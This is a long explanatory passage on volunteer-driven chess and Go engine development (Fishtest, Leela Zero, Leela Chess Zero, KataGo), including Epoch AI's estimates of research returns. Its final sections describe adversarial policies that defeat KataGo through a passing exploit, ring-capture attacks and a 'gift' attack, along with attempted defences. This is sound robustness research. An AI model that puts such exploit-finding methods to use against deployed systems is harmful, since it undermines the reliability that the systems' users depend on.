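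Linscott agreed that ideas mattered most, but said that running games on many computers was laborious and that Fishtest would do that work. It would also let everyone see which ideas had failed. Steve Maughan thought that a public stream of results would "spark some new ideas". Marco Costalba, then Stockfish's maintainer, saw Fishtest as the third step in opening up engine development, after publishing the code of each release and then every change between releases. Most engine authors still kept their work secret.

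At that point Fishtest had used at most six computers at once and played just over 400,000 games. Stockfish gained about 120 Elo points in the system's first year. Version 6 later gained 50 points over its predecessor, and version 7 gained about 60 over version 6.

For Stockfish 15, released in 2022, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or one in 65. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year, about 27 times as many as Houdart's two servers could have played. Luck can explain only a few of the 200. A worthless patch has a 5% chance of passing the short test and about a 1.2% chance of passing the long one, whose lower bound is above zero. If all 13,000 changes had been worthless and had gone through both tests, only about eight would have passed. This estimate doesn't apply to simplifications, which are supposed to pass without a gain.

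These figures support Houdart on one point: good ideas are scarce, even among people who know the engine well. The largest jump also came from a new idea, the neural network evaluation introduced in Stockfish 12 in 2020. In the project's own measurements, that release gained 174 to 217 Elo over Stockfish 11, depending on the openings. But Houdart was wrong that the rest would not amount to much. From Stockfish 7 to Stockfish 15, the total gain in fast games was 555 to 661 Elo, so at least 380 came from the other seven releases. Most of that progress, including improvements to the network, came in steps too small to recognise without large-scale testing.

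### Estimating the returns to research

Fishtest's public records show how much testing the project did each day, and its match results show how much the engine improved. Few research efforts leave such detailed data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used these data in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) to study how progress responds to research effort. All three work at Epoch AI, which studies trends in artificial intelligence.

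Their model comes from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

I is the research effort, measured as the number of tests Fishtest completed per day. A is the engine's efficiency, which doubles when a new version needs half the computing time to play as well as the old one. They converted Elo into efficiency at a fixed rate of about 99 points per doubling. θ is a constant, λ sets how strongly progress responds to extra effort, and β sets how much harder further progress becomes as the engine improves.

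The estimates from 255 measurements of strength between 2013 and 2024 are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. Doubling the number of tests therefore speeds up progress by about 31%, while doubling the engine's efficiency slows it by about 28%. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. If effort grew steadily by 10% a year, efficiency would eventually grow by about 8% a year.

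A simpler method, dividing the 55% annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests, would have given a very different answer of 2.4. But that method works only if both have been growing steadily for a long time, which was not the case.

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why Epoch AI wanted the number. Suppose AI systems did all the research on making AI software more efficient, using a fixed amount of computing hardware. Better software would then amount to more researchers, who would improve the software again. If the returns are above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, and if they are below 1, progress slows down. Stockfish's figure is slightly below 1, which Epoch AI called weak evidence against such an acceleration. Epoch AI could not rule out a value above 1, because 1 is little more than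 one standard error from the estimate. The median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem solver were all above 1, but Epoch AI put more weight on chess because each of the others rested on a single growth rate.

The chess estimate has problems too. Erdil and colleagues found a statistically significant link between testing and progress (p = 0.004), but contributors may run more tests when improvements seem easier to find, in which case progress would be driving the testing. The test count also omits ideas from elsewhere, such as the neural network that caused the jump in 2020. Efficiency gains also depend on the length of the game. By Stockfish's own measurements, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 17 in short games and about 16 times as much in long ones.

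A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, similarly criticizes estimates for AI software because the measures of both effort and progress are "very imperfect". Epoch AI also warned that its model leaves out the computing time that experiments need, which better software may not reduce. For example, Fishtest games run on a fixed clock, so a more efficient engine searches deeper in its 10 seconds, but the next test takes just as long.

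## Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero: rebuilding a company's result with volunteers

Fishtest's volunteers lend their computers to test changes that people have written. From late 2017, volunteers also lent computers to train neural networks. Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, and Gary Linscott, who had launched Fishtest, soon started a chess version, Leela Chess Zero. Both projects worked from DeepMind's papers because the company released neither its code nor its networks.

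### What DeepMind published

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues. A single network estimates the winner and gives a probability for every legal move. When the engine's Monte Carlo tree search reaches a new position, it uses the network's estimate of the winner instead of playing random games. It first tries the moves that the network rates as likely.

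In self-play the engine ran 1,600 simulations for each move. The share of simulations that a move receives is usually a better guide than the network's first guess, because the search has looked ahead. Training therefore pulls the network's probabilities towards those shares, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. For each position it tries to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π × ln p

where z is the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate on the same scale, p is the network's probability for a move and π is that move's share of the simulations. A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large. Suppose the network gives two moves 50% each, and the search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on one of them. The second part of the formula is then 0.69. If the network had answered 75% and 25%, it would have been 0.56, the lowest possible value.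 A better network improves the search, which then provides better targets for the next network.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) divides the system into four parts. Self-play machines played games using the best network so far. A store kept the latest 500,000 games. A training machine drew random positions from the store and adjusted a copy of the network. After every 1,000 training steps, an evaluator played 400 games between the copy and the best network, and replaced the best network if the copy won at least 55%, a step called gating. The three-day version played 4.9 million games in training and the 40-day version played 29 million, according to slides by Zitnick, Gong and colleagues.

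DeepMind did not say how many self-play machines it had used, so outsiders could not work out how much computing the project took. It also left out the constant that controls how much the search explores moves it has rarely tried. Tian and colleagues at Facebook therefore trained networks with values of 0.5, 1.5 and 5, and 1.5 did clearly best.

### AlphaZero's match with Stockfish

In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues announced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It trained for chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips made for neural networks. It then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, 25 of them as White, and drawing 72. The score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo.

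Chess programmers objected to the conditions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish 8, a version that was a year old. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves for hard ones, as it normally does. Its 64 threads shared only 1 GB of memory for storing positions they had already examined, enough for roughly 100 million positions. Stockfish was searching 70 million a second. AlphaZero searched only 80,000 a second, but it ran on four TPUs, and there was no agreed way to compare those with ordinary processors.

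An article on ChessBase's website, *Leela Chess Zero*, said the critics had overlooked the main point, that a completely new method had produced a world-class engine within 24 hours.

DeepMind answered most of the objections in a fuller paper in *Science* in December 2018. This time Stockfish 8 had 44 processor cores, 32 GB of memory and three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest. That is a score of 57.5%, or a lead of about 52 Elo, half its lead in the first match. It also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. The original conditions had exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, but it was still the stronger engine on the hardware DeepMind used.

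### The 1,700-year estimate

Leela Zero's documentation describes the program as "for all intents and purposes" an open source AlphaGo Zero, but without the trained weights. Pascutto estimated that recomputing the weights on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years. If he meant the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, and a game lasts about 200 moves, the training needed about 9 trillion network evaluations. His figure implies a home computer that performs about 170 evaluations a second.

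His answer was to share the work among volunteers and start with a smaller network. A thousand such computers would need 1.7 years instead of 1,700, and a smaller network reduces the work further. These networks are stacks of blocks, each with two layers of filters, and the work per position grows with the number of blocks and the square of the number of filters. AlphaGo Zero's largest network had 40 blocks of 256 filters. The example in Leela Zero's training instructions has 6 blocks of 128, so it needs about 1/27 of the work per position. A small network learns the basics quickly but soon stops improving. The project can then train a larger one on the games it has already collected and continue from there.

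By April 2018 Leela Zero's best network had 15 blocks of 192 filters. According to the *Leela Zero progress thread* on the Online Go Server forum, the later move to 20 blocks brought no immediate gain, but the larger networks then began to improve.

A volunteer needed only a computer with a reasonably modern graphics card. The work went round in a loop:

1. The volunteer's program connects to the server and downloads the best network.
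2. It plays a game against itself and records each position, the search's share for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass) and the winner.
3. It uploads the game and starts another. Volunteers can quit at any time by closing the window.
4. Training on the recent games produces candidate networks.
5. Volunteers' computers play a match between a candidate and the best network. If the candidate passes, the workers download it and use it for self-play.

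This work is easy to divide because no game depends on another, so workers don't need to communicate with each other. A slow home connection is enough because a game record is about a megabyte before compression. If a worker disconnects, the project loses one unfinished game. Games that arrive late or were played by an older network are still useful because training draws on hundreds of thousands of past games.

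Training is harder to spread over many computers, but it is a small part of the total computation. In Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, 2,000 GPUs played the games and only eight did the training. Using more GPUs for training would have made the network worse, because it would have gone over the same games too often. Tian and colleagues had about 13 new games for each training step, and found that training suffered when the ratio fell well below ten.

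Pascutto also changed DeepMind's design slightly. The original network could detect the edge of the board more easily when playing Black, because of how its inputs encoded the colour to move. Leela Zero uses 18 input grids instead of 17 to remove this difference.

### What the 55% rule let through

Leela Zero copied AlphaGo Zero's gate, which required a new network to win 220 of 400 games against the current best. If the two are equally strong, the new network wins 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10. A score of 220 is two standard deviations above average, and an equally strong network reaches it about 2.6% of the time. But the project kept submitting candidates, and the chance that at least one of ten equally strong candidates passes is 1 − 0.974^10, or about 23%.

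The gate also rejected most real improvements:

| True gain (Elo) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| −20 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 35 | 52% |
| 70 | 98% |

These figures are for matches of exactly 400 games. Leela Zero ended some matches early using a sequential test, which changes the figures slightly.

By 2019 most of the gains between Leela Zero networks were small. Vargo, in *LZ's progression*, and other members of the Life in 19x19 forum followed the results. To be promoted, a new network had to score about 55% against its predecessor, a lead of 35 Elo, so ten promotions should have added about 350 Elo. But in August 2019 network 239 scored only 53% against network 230, nine promotions earlier. Network 240 scored 56% against the same opponent, and 58% when a volunteer repeated the match, which implies a gain of 43 to 58 Elo from ten promotions. More extensive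 tests found a gain of about 5 Elo per promotion since network 174.

Selection bias can explain most of the gap, as with Stockfish's patches. When the true gain is 5 Elo, a candidate needs luck to score 55%, which takes about 20 attempts on average. The project's public graph showed the sum of the measured gains, so it climbed past 13,000 Elo while the engine improved much more slowly. Tian and colleagues saw similar inflation in their own run. When they measured each network against the previous one, more frequent comparisons gave a higher total, and the results didn't show a stretch of training in which the network got worse.

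Another drawback of gating was that all the workers went on producing games with the old network until a candidate passed. AlphaZero dropped the gate and always used the latest weights. Tian and colleagues compared the two methods by training a five-block network with each for 12 hours, and the one trained without a gate beat the other 100 games to 0. They attributed this to higher throughput, since the machines never had to wait for an evaluation. A single short run with such a small network shows little about a project that runs for years.

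SAI, a Go project that grew out of Leela Zero, chose a compromise. Its developers had tried training without a gate on small boards, which worked, but the engine's strength went up and down. They then trained about ten candidates at a time, gave each a match of only 50 games against the current network, and promoted the best one even if it had won less than half. The matches were meant only to avoid very bad networks.

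### Facebook's ELF OpenGo

On 2 May 2018 Facebook released the code and weights of ELF OpenGo, its reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, under a licence that let anyone reuse them. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, first reported that it had beaten Leela Zero 200–0. Leela Zero's developers pointed out that their engine had been running with less time than Facebook intended, so Facebook replayed the match with 50 seconds a move for both sides and changed the score to 198–2. ELF OpenGo won a longer series 980–18, a lead of about 700 Elo. It also won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, who had unlimited time to think.

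Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF could use each other's networks because both had followed DeepMind's published design. Someone soon converted Facebook's weights and ran them in a match on Leela Zero's volunteer computers. Uberdude reported in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights* that the match had to stop because the conversion was faulty and ELF was losing badly. A working conversion was ready by 4 May. In Althöfer's thread *Message by Facebook AI group* (2018) on the computer-go mailing list, Pascutto thanked Facebook for making its data public and, without naming DeepMind, wrote that Facebook had "soundly beaten some of their competition in this regard".

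Leela Zero then trained on games that ELF's networks had played as well as its own. David Wu, who wrote the rival engine KataGo, noted in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) that this probably made Leela Zero learn faster. According to the *Leela Zero progress thread*, volunteers also trained a 40-block network on a mixture of ELF and Leela games. It was about as strong as a newer ELF network that had beaten Leela Zero's best network 18–2. The 40-block network was too slow to take over all the self-play, so the project planned to use its games to improve the smaller networks.

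Leela Zero's later strength is therefore not purely the work of volunteers. Facebook's main training run for ELF used 2,000 data-centre GPUs for about 16 days, equivalent to one GPU running for some 88 years, and Leela Zero got part of the benefit without doing that computation. But the volunteers had built the strongest open source Go engine before ELF came out.

ELF's developers could not reproduce the network they had released because they had altered the code while training it. They trained a new network from scratch that was about 150 Elo stronger. Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019) announced the retrained network, and the accompanying data included 20 million self-play games.

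ELF and Leela Zero also shared a weakness in ladders. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a group with every move and the other keeps extending it, often across the whole board. Whether the group escapes may depend on a single stone far away. Beginners learn ladders after a few examples, but late in its training ELF still made mistakes in a set of 100 test positions, even with 6,400 simulations a move. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular cases. Earlier versions of AlphaGo received information about ladders as input, but AlphaGo Zero did not, because DeepMind wanted it to learn everything from the rules. Leela Zero took the same approach.

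### The end of Leela Zero

In December 2019 Pascutto told contributors that 500,000 games had gone by without a promotion. *End of Leela Zero Development January 31 2020* (Sigaty, 2019) reproduces his message on Life in 19x19. Pascutto had enlarged the set of recent games used for training to 750,000 and, one last time, lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. He wrote that if this failed, the first training run was nearly over, and that he had no time or energy for a second. He said the project had been much more successful than he expected but had taken up a lot of his time, especially in the first year.

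Pascutto suggested that contributors start a Leela Zero 2.0 or move to SAI or KataGo. He planned to keep the server running until 31 January 2020, and longer if the networks improved again. Three more networks had passed by 22 December, and the server stayed open until February 2021. By then Leela Zero had been playing games for over three years, and it had played more than 11.4 million well before that.

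### Leela Chess Zero and the −50 Elo rule

Linscott started Leela Chess Zero in January 2018 by combining Stockfish's code with Leela Zero's, which the GPL on both programs allowed. At first a new network had to score 55% to be promoted here too. On 29 March he announced that the server would now promote any network that measured no more than 50 Elo worse than the current one. Linscott (2018), in *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*, called this "basically 'always-promote'" with some protection against large regressions, and said it was still not statistically sound.

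A contributor named jkiliani explained the reasons in the same thread. A match of a few hundred games could not show whether a slightly worse result was real. Reinforcement learning also benefits when the network soon plays using what it has just learned, because the new games reveal its mistakes. A strict gate could leave the network stuck where every small change made it weaker, even if a better version existed further away. A network with a serious bug would still fail.

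Michel Van den Bergh, who had worked on Fishtest's statistics, pointed out that strict testing suits Stockfish, but a network that gets worse can still improve with more training. He also warned that promoting only networks with a positive result would make the graph rise through luck, even if none of them was stronger.

Other contributors were not convinced, because each match compared a network only with the one before it, so losses could add up. One contributor noted that three networks in a row had passed with results of −46, −28 and −18, a total loss of 92 Elo, although the server would have rejected a single drop of 56. Lyudmil Antonov compared the rule to letting organisms with harmful mutations survive, and said that the project had needed about 30 networks to get back to the same level after three dips on the progress graph.

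Most of these differences were too small to interpret. With few draws, the standard error of a 500-game match is about 16 Elo, so an equally strong network could easily score −18. One member reported that network 94 was about 40 Elo weaker than network 83, but only 64 games into a match, when the standard error is over 40. Another cited a match in which network 92 had beaten network 83 by 20 Elo. Van den Bergh also objected that the test matches kept repeating a few openings, so adding up their results could not produce a reliable graph. Antonov admitted that progress had begun to slow before the rule changed. Nobody seems to have trained two copies from the same starting point, one with the rule and one without.

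By October the project's description of its training no longer mentioned a match that a network had to pass. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 training* (2018) describes a server that collected a batch of games, 32,000 in one run, updated the weights and released the new network. Results from quick matches between networks were still graphed, but the article warned against taking the graph's ups and downs seriously. Between networks 21,600 and 21,900 the graph fell a long way, while results against other engines were flat or rising.

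### From 67 million games to the championship

Volunteers had played about 67 million games by late August 2018, or roughly 290,000 a day since January. That was about 1/400 of AlphaZero's rate for chess. The developers used the first 15 million games for preliminary tests and the rest for a run called test 10, which produced the first high-quality networks. When test 10 stopped improving, they fixed two small bugs, changed some settings and started again from random weights. The networks also grew. Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* lists sizes from 6 blocks of 64 filters to 20 blocks of 256, and the largest needs about 53 times as much computation per position as the smallest.

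A team around Alexander Lyashuk rewrote the engine for speed and called it Lc0. It first played in TCEC in April 2018. In August it won the fourth division and came third in the division above. In the next season it won three divisions in a row and reached the 100-game final, which it lost to Stockfish by a single point, in February 2019. It won the title that May and again in April 2020:

| Final | Lc0 wins | Stockfish wins | Draws | Score |
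|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 9 | 10 | 81 | 49½–50½ |
| May 2019 | 14 | 7 | 79 | 53½–46½ |
| April 2020 | 17 | 12 | 71 | 52½–47½ |

Over the three finals, Lc0 won 40 games and lost 29. If the engines had been equally strong, the difference between wins and losses would have had a standard deviation of about √69, or 8 games, so a lead of 11 is not strong evidence that Lc0 was better. But the volunteers' engine had caught up with the best conventional engine about a year after it started from random play.

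Stockfish won the following final, and it adopted a neural network later that year. Lc0 has not taken the TCEC title back.

Since 2022, Leela Chess Zero has used transformers, the design behind large language models, instead of convolutional networks. A convolutional filter covers only neighbouring squares, so information needs several layers to cross the board. A transformer can relate any two squares directly, which suits a game where a bishop can attack from the opposite corner. DeepMind noted in 2017 that long-range moves made chess a less natural fit than Go for AlphaGo's networks. The project is still open source under the GPL, and its latest stable version, 0.32.1, came out in November 2025.

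## KataGo: cheaper training, a few large donors and a flaw outsiders found

KataGo was one of the engines that Pascutto recommended to Leela Zero's contributors when that project ended. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, published it in 2019, and by 2022 it was the strongest Go engine the public could download. Like Leela Zero, it started from random play and learned from its own games. Wu's changes to the training reduced the computation needed so much that KataGo surpassed Facebook's ELF OpenGo with fewer than 30 GPUs.

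### Getting more out of each game

A self-play engine trains its network to predict the winner and to suggest moves, and these tasks need different amounts of search. Each game provides only one result for training the winner prediction, so that prediction improves fastest with many games, even if the play is slightly worse. Every turn provides a training target for the move probabilities, but that target is useful only when the search has looked far enough ahead to improve on the network's first guess. AlphaZero used 800 simulations for every move, which suits training the move probabilities better than training the winner prediction.

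In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu instead varied how many positions KataGo searched each turn. At the start of his main run, it searched 600 positions on a random quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, and it recorded only the deeply searched turns for training. This averaged 225 positions a turn, so the same computing time produced 2.7 times as many games as searching 600 every turn. The number of deeply searched examples fell by only a third. After two days, Wu raised the two figures to 1,000 and 200.

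He also gave the network more to learn from each game by training it to predict the final score and the owner of each of the board's 361 points, as well as the winner. Wu argues that this helps because the result alone does not show where a game was lost. If the network misjudged one corner, the ownership map shows that the error was there. The extra predictions also made KataGo more useful to players, who can see a likely score and territory map for any position.

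Wu's third main change was to add what he called global pooling to the network. Convolutional filters pass information across the board only step by step, so a few of KataGo's layers take the average and maximum of each feature over the whole board and pass them back to every point. Distant events matter in Go because of ko, a kind of fight in which a player may not recapture a stone at once and must first make a threat elsewhere.

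To measure what each change was worth, Wu ran shorter training runs of about two days, leaving out one at a time:

| Change left out | Elo lost | Extra training time needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Varying search effort | 87 | 1.37 times as long |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing those tries from the training data | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 times |
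| Predicting the opponent's next move | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and rules about passing | 161 | 1.55 times |

The Go-specific inputs include marks on stones that a ladder would capture, which AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero did without.

The six factors multiply to about 9. Wu thought this was too low, because the benefits of several changes were still growing when he stopped the short runs. But he did not train a version with none of the changes, so it isn't known how much their effects overlap.

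The total saving in computing was larger than the six changes explain, and Wu attributed the rest to differences in engineering. His main run took 19 days on at most 28 V100s, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, which is about 1.4 years of work for one V100. He put ELF OpenGo at 74 years on the same chip. (The 88 years given earlier cover Facebook's whole run, but Wu counted only up to the point where Facebook took its final network.) KataGo therefore used about a fiftieth of the computing, and it was stronger than ELF OpenGo by roughly 70 to 100 Elo. It won 239 of 400 games when both engines had 1,600 simulations a move, and 254 of 400 when both had 7.5 seconds a move on one GPU.

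Wu's comparison with Leela Zero, which he estimated to have needed at least ten times as much computing as KataGo, is much rougher. Some of Leela Zero's game records were no longer online, and bugs had slowed the first 10–15% of its run. Other errors favoured Leela Zero. Wu left out the computing used to generate the ELF games it had trained on, and he compared the engines at equal numbers of simulations, which favoured its slow 40-block network. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, the comparison probably showed Leela Zero "quite over-favorably".

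### Who supplies the public run

Wu trained KataGo three times on rented machines and clusters, partly with Jane Street's support. The third run ended in June 2020, and on 28 November 2020 he opened a fourth to volunteers, who continued from where the third had stopped. Volunteers create an account and run either KataGo itself or KaTrain, a graphical program for studying Go. The software plays games and uploads them. A month after the fourth run began, a member of the Life in 19x19 forum wrote in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* (2020) that a new strongest network was appearing every two or three days "with only 20 users, wow".

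The run is still going, and its website publishes how much each account has contributed. KataGo's statistics from April 2024 and later copies from April 2026 and July 2026 give these totals:

| | April 2024 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users since the start | 1,092 | 1,385 | 1,413 |
| Self-play games since the start | 59.7 million | 93.4 million | 95.3 million |
| Users in the past week | 43 | 51 | 30 |
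| Self-play games in the past week | 131,945 | 314,152 | 132,971 |

Most of the 1,413 users are no longer active, and 15 of them had played 62% of all games by July 2026. The top five had played 36%, down from 37% in April, and the largest account, yaoge123, had played 11%. The other 1,400 or so users had played about 26,000 games each on average. Accounts show only a username, so it is hard to tell whether a large one belongs to an enthusiast with many GPUs or to a company.

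The work can be even more concentrated in a single week. During the April 2026 week, the user congxinzhisong played 188,092 games, or 60% of the total. In the July week this user played 42,971, still the largest share at 32%. The run's weekly output fell by more than half between those weeks, and this user accounted for 80% of the drop. The run can continue after losing a large donor, though more slowly, because the games already uploaded stay useful.

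Volunteers have also run about two million games solely to rate the networks. The project matches each network against a variety of others and fits a single set of ratings to all the results, whereas Leela Zero added up each network's gain over the last. The ratings may still be "mildly inflated", according to the project's website, because KataGo networks only play each other.

### Networks from outside the main run

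The strongest networks of early 2026 were trained outside the project's main run. In March the project published one by a researcher called hzy, who had trained it mostly on the volunteers' public data with a different optimiser (the procedure that decides how each training step changes the weights). A company called ZhiziGo sponsored the work. In April hzy and ZhiziGo supplied a larger network and the extra data they had used to train it. The volunteers' computers began using this network for self-play, and by July a later version of it was the strongest network with a reliable rating. The project had come to depend on a company's help for its best networks, which still relied on years of the volunteers' games.

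These networks will probably be surpassed soon. On 29 July KataGo released its first version that supports transformers, and described the new networks as "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". The main run was due to switch to them once enough volunteers had updated their software. A week after the release, the Go analysis service AI Sensei had already moved its servers to the strongest transformer. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, customers got better analysis at about the same speed.

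Other people have trained KataGo's networks further, and the results can be downloaded from KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. The contributor Friday9i spent months adapting one network to boards larger than 19 × 19, and most of a year training another on a single problem, often called the hardest in Go, from an eighteenth-century Japanese collection. A group of competitive players improved a KataGo network privately in 2024 and used it themselves before it became public in April 2025.

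### Winning by passing

Open weights also let outsiders attack KataGo. In November 2022 a team from MIT, the University of California, Berkeley and FAR AI, a non-profit research institute, trained an engine solely to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) calls this engine the adversary.

The adversary learned much as KataGo did, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than itself and trained only on its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random weights and would have lost every game against the latest KataGo, so the team first matched it against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, then against stronger ones as it began to win.

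The adversary trained for 20 GPU-days, using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training had. It then won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's latest network playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player.

The adversary exploited the Tromp-Taylor rules that KataGo used, a version of Go's rules written for computers. Under these rules, the game ends when both players pass, every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area scores for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The adversary took one corner and scattered hopeless stones through the rest of the board. KataGo, far ahead by human reckoning, passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. The adversary's corner counted, but the stray stones kept KataGo's territory from counting.

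Go players objected that this exploited a scoring rule and showed nothing about how well KataGo played Go. Human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won easily. The wins were legal, because KataGo had trained under this rule and was set to use it, but the objection was fair. The trick also depended on KataGo barely looking ahead. When KataGo ran just eight simulations a move, the adversary won only 15% of games with the adversary's usual search, and 88% with a much slower search that simulated KataGo's own search exactly.

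The researchers answered the objection by changing KataGo so that it could not pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games against it. The patched KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither used search, which makes it about 30 Elo weaker. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched version.

### The cyclic attack

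The second adversary wins by capturing stones. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, usually around a small group of the adversary's own, and then surrounds the ring from outside. For most of the game, KataGo's network gives it a winning chance of more than 99%. That estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring, when it is too late to save the game.

More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

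| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations a move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Ten million simulations take more than an hour a move on a high-end home computer. The last two results each rest on 50 games, so either could be off by more than ten percentage points, but the adversary was clearly still winning most games. The adversary used only 600 simulations a move and did no better with more.

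Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computing used to train the KataGo network it beat. That much extra training might have made KataGo itself somewhat stronger, so the researchers needed to show that the adversary was exploiting a particular weakness and not just playing better Go. As evidence, *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records two games in which Tony Wang, a Go novice on the team, beat the adversary by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The adversary beat KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat novices, yet a novice beat the adversary. Elo ratings cannot describe a circle like this, and KataGo's self-play had not revealed it.

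The attack also worked on engines the adversary had never played. According to the same website's *Transfer*, the adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo and 6.1% against Leela Zero without further training, while predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network. A player that loses to novices should win no games against either engine, and both ran tens of thousands of simulations per move.

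People did better than the adversary on unfamiliar engines, because they could adapt. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. On KGS he beat the strongest engine available there, a customised KataGo, in 14 of 15 games. He captured the ring in the other game too, but the engine had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won a game after giving it nine stones. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they ran 100,000 simulations a move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096. Other players have since used the attack on ELF, Leela Zero, SAI and FineArt, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent.

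Professionals had long stopped expecting to beat top engines by ordinary play. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's best players, won a match against KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, apparently without using the ring trick. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* treated the win as a landmark. Pelrine, a lower-ranked player, gave the engine nine stones and still won, which shows how much the flaw helped.

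To find the cause, the researchers compared how the network processed two nearly identical positions, one with a ring and one where a single stone broke it. The processing was much alike up to layer 25, but a few features differed sharply at layer 26. When KataGo was later trained to recognise rings, the same features changed. Wu suspected that the network judged whether a group was safe by passing information from each stone to its neighbours, and that this local rule failed on large groups. In a ring, for instance, information can travel back to its starting point, where the network might count the same liberties twice. The global pooling layers did not prevent this.

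### Retraining KataGo

Wu started repairing the flaw in mid-December 2022. He began 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way, to train the network on how such games end. At the run's average pace of about 47,000 games a day, that was fewer than 40 games a day. He kept the share small to avoid weakening KataGo in ordinary games, and later raised it to a few tenths of a percent as he added other kinds of ring that online players had found.

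The repair worked against the adversary it targeted. According to the project's page *Early adversarial training*, a KataGo network from May 2023 beat the original cyclic adversary in 94% of games without any search. In another test, with 32 simulations a move, the network won all 50 games.

But the team then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against networks that had received the new training. The adversary recovered, winning 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 simulations a move and seven of 40 at 100,000. The new attack still used a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. KataGo had learned to recognise the particular rings in its training games, and this did not carry over fully to rings of other shapes in other places. The extra training still helped, since the attack now needed more computing for each win.

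### Testing other defences

The obvious response to the flaw is to train the engine more and in other ways. Tseng, McLean and colleagues, including Wang and Pelrine, tried this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They reasoned that Go should be an easy place to fix such a flaw, because the engines are far stronger than people, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and amateurs can explain to a beginner how to avoid the trap.

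They first attacked KataGo's own repaired networks. Then they trained their own version of KataGo through nine rounds, in which an adversary looked for a way to win and KataGo trained against it. In each round 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. Finally, they built an engine around a transformer, in case convolutional networks were the cause. For each defence they trained a fresh adversary:

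| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attack's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a tiny group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

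In the gift attack, which did not use a ring, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones as if it could then capture one back. The recapture would have repeated an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid, and the adversary had arranged the stones so that one of its own dead groups then came back to life. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, so it had the information to avoid the mistake. Training the gift adversary took 6% of the computing used to train the network it beat. The attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

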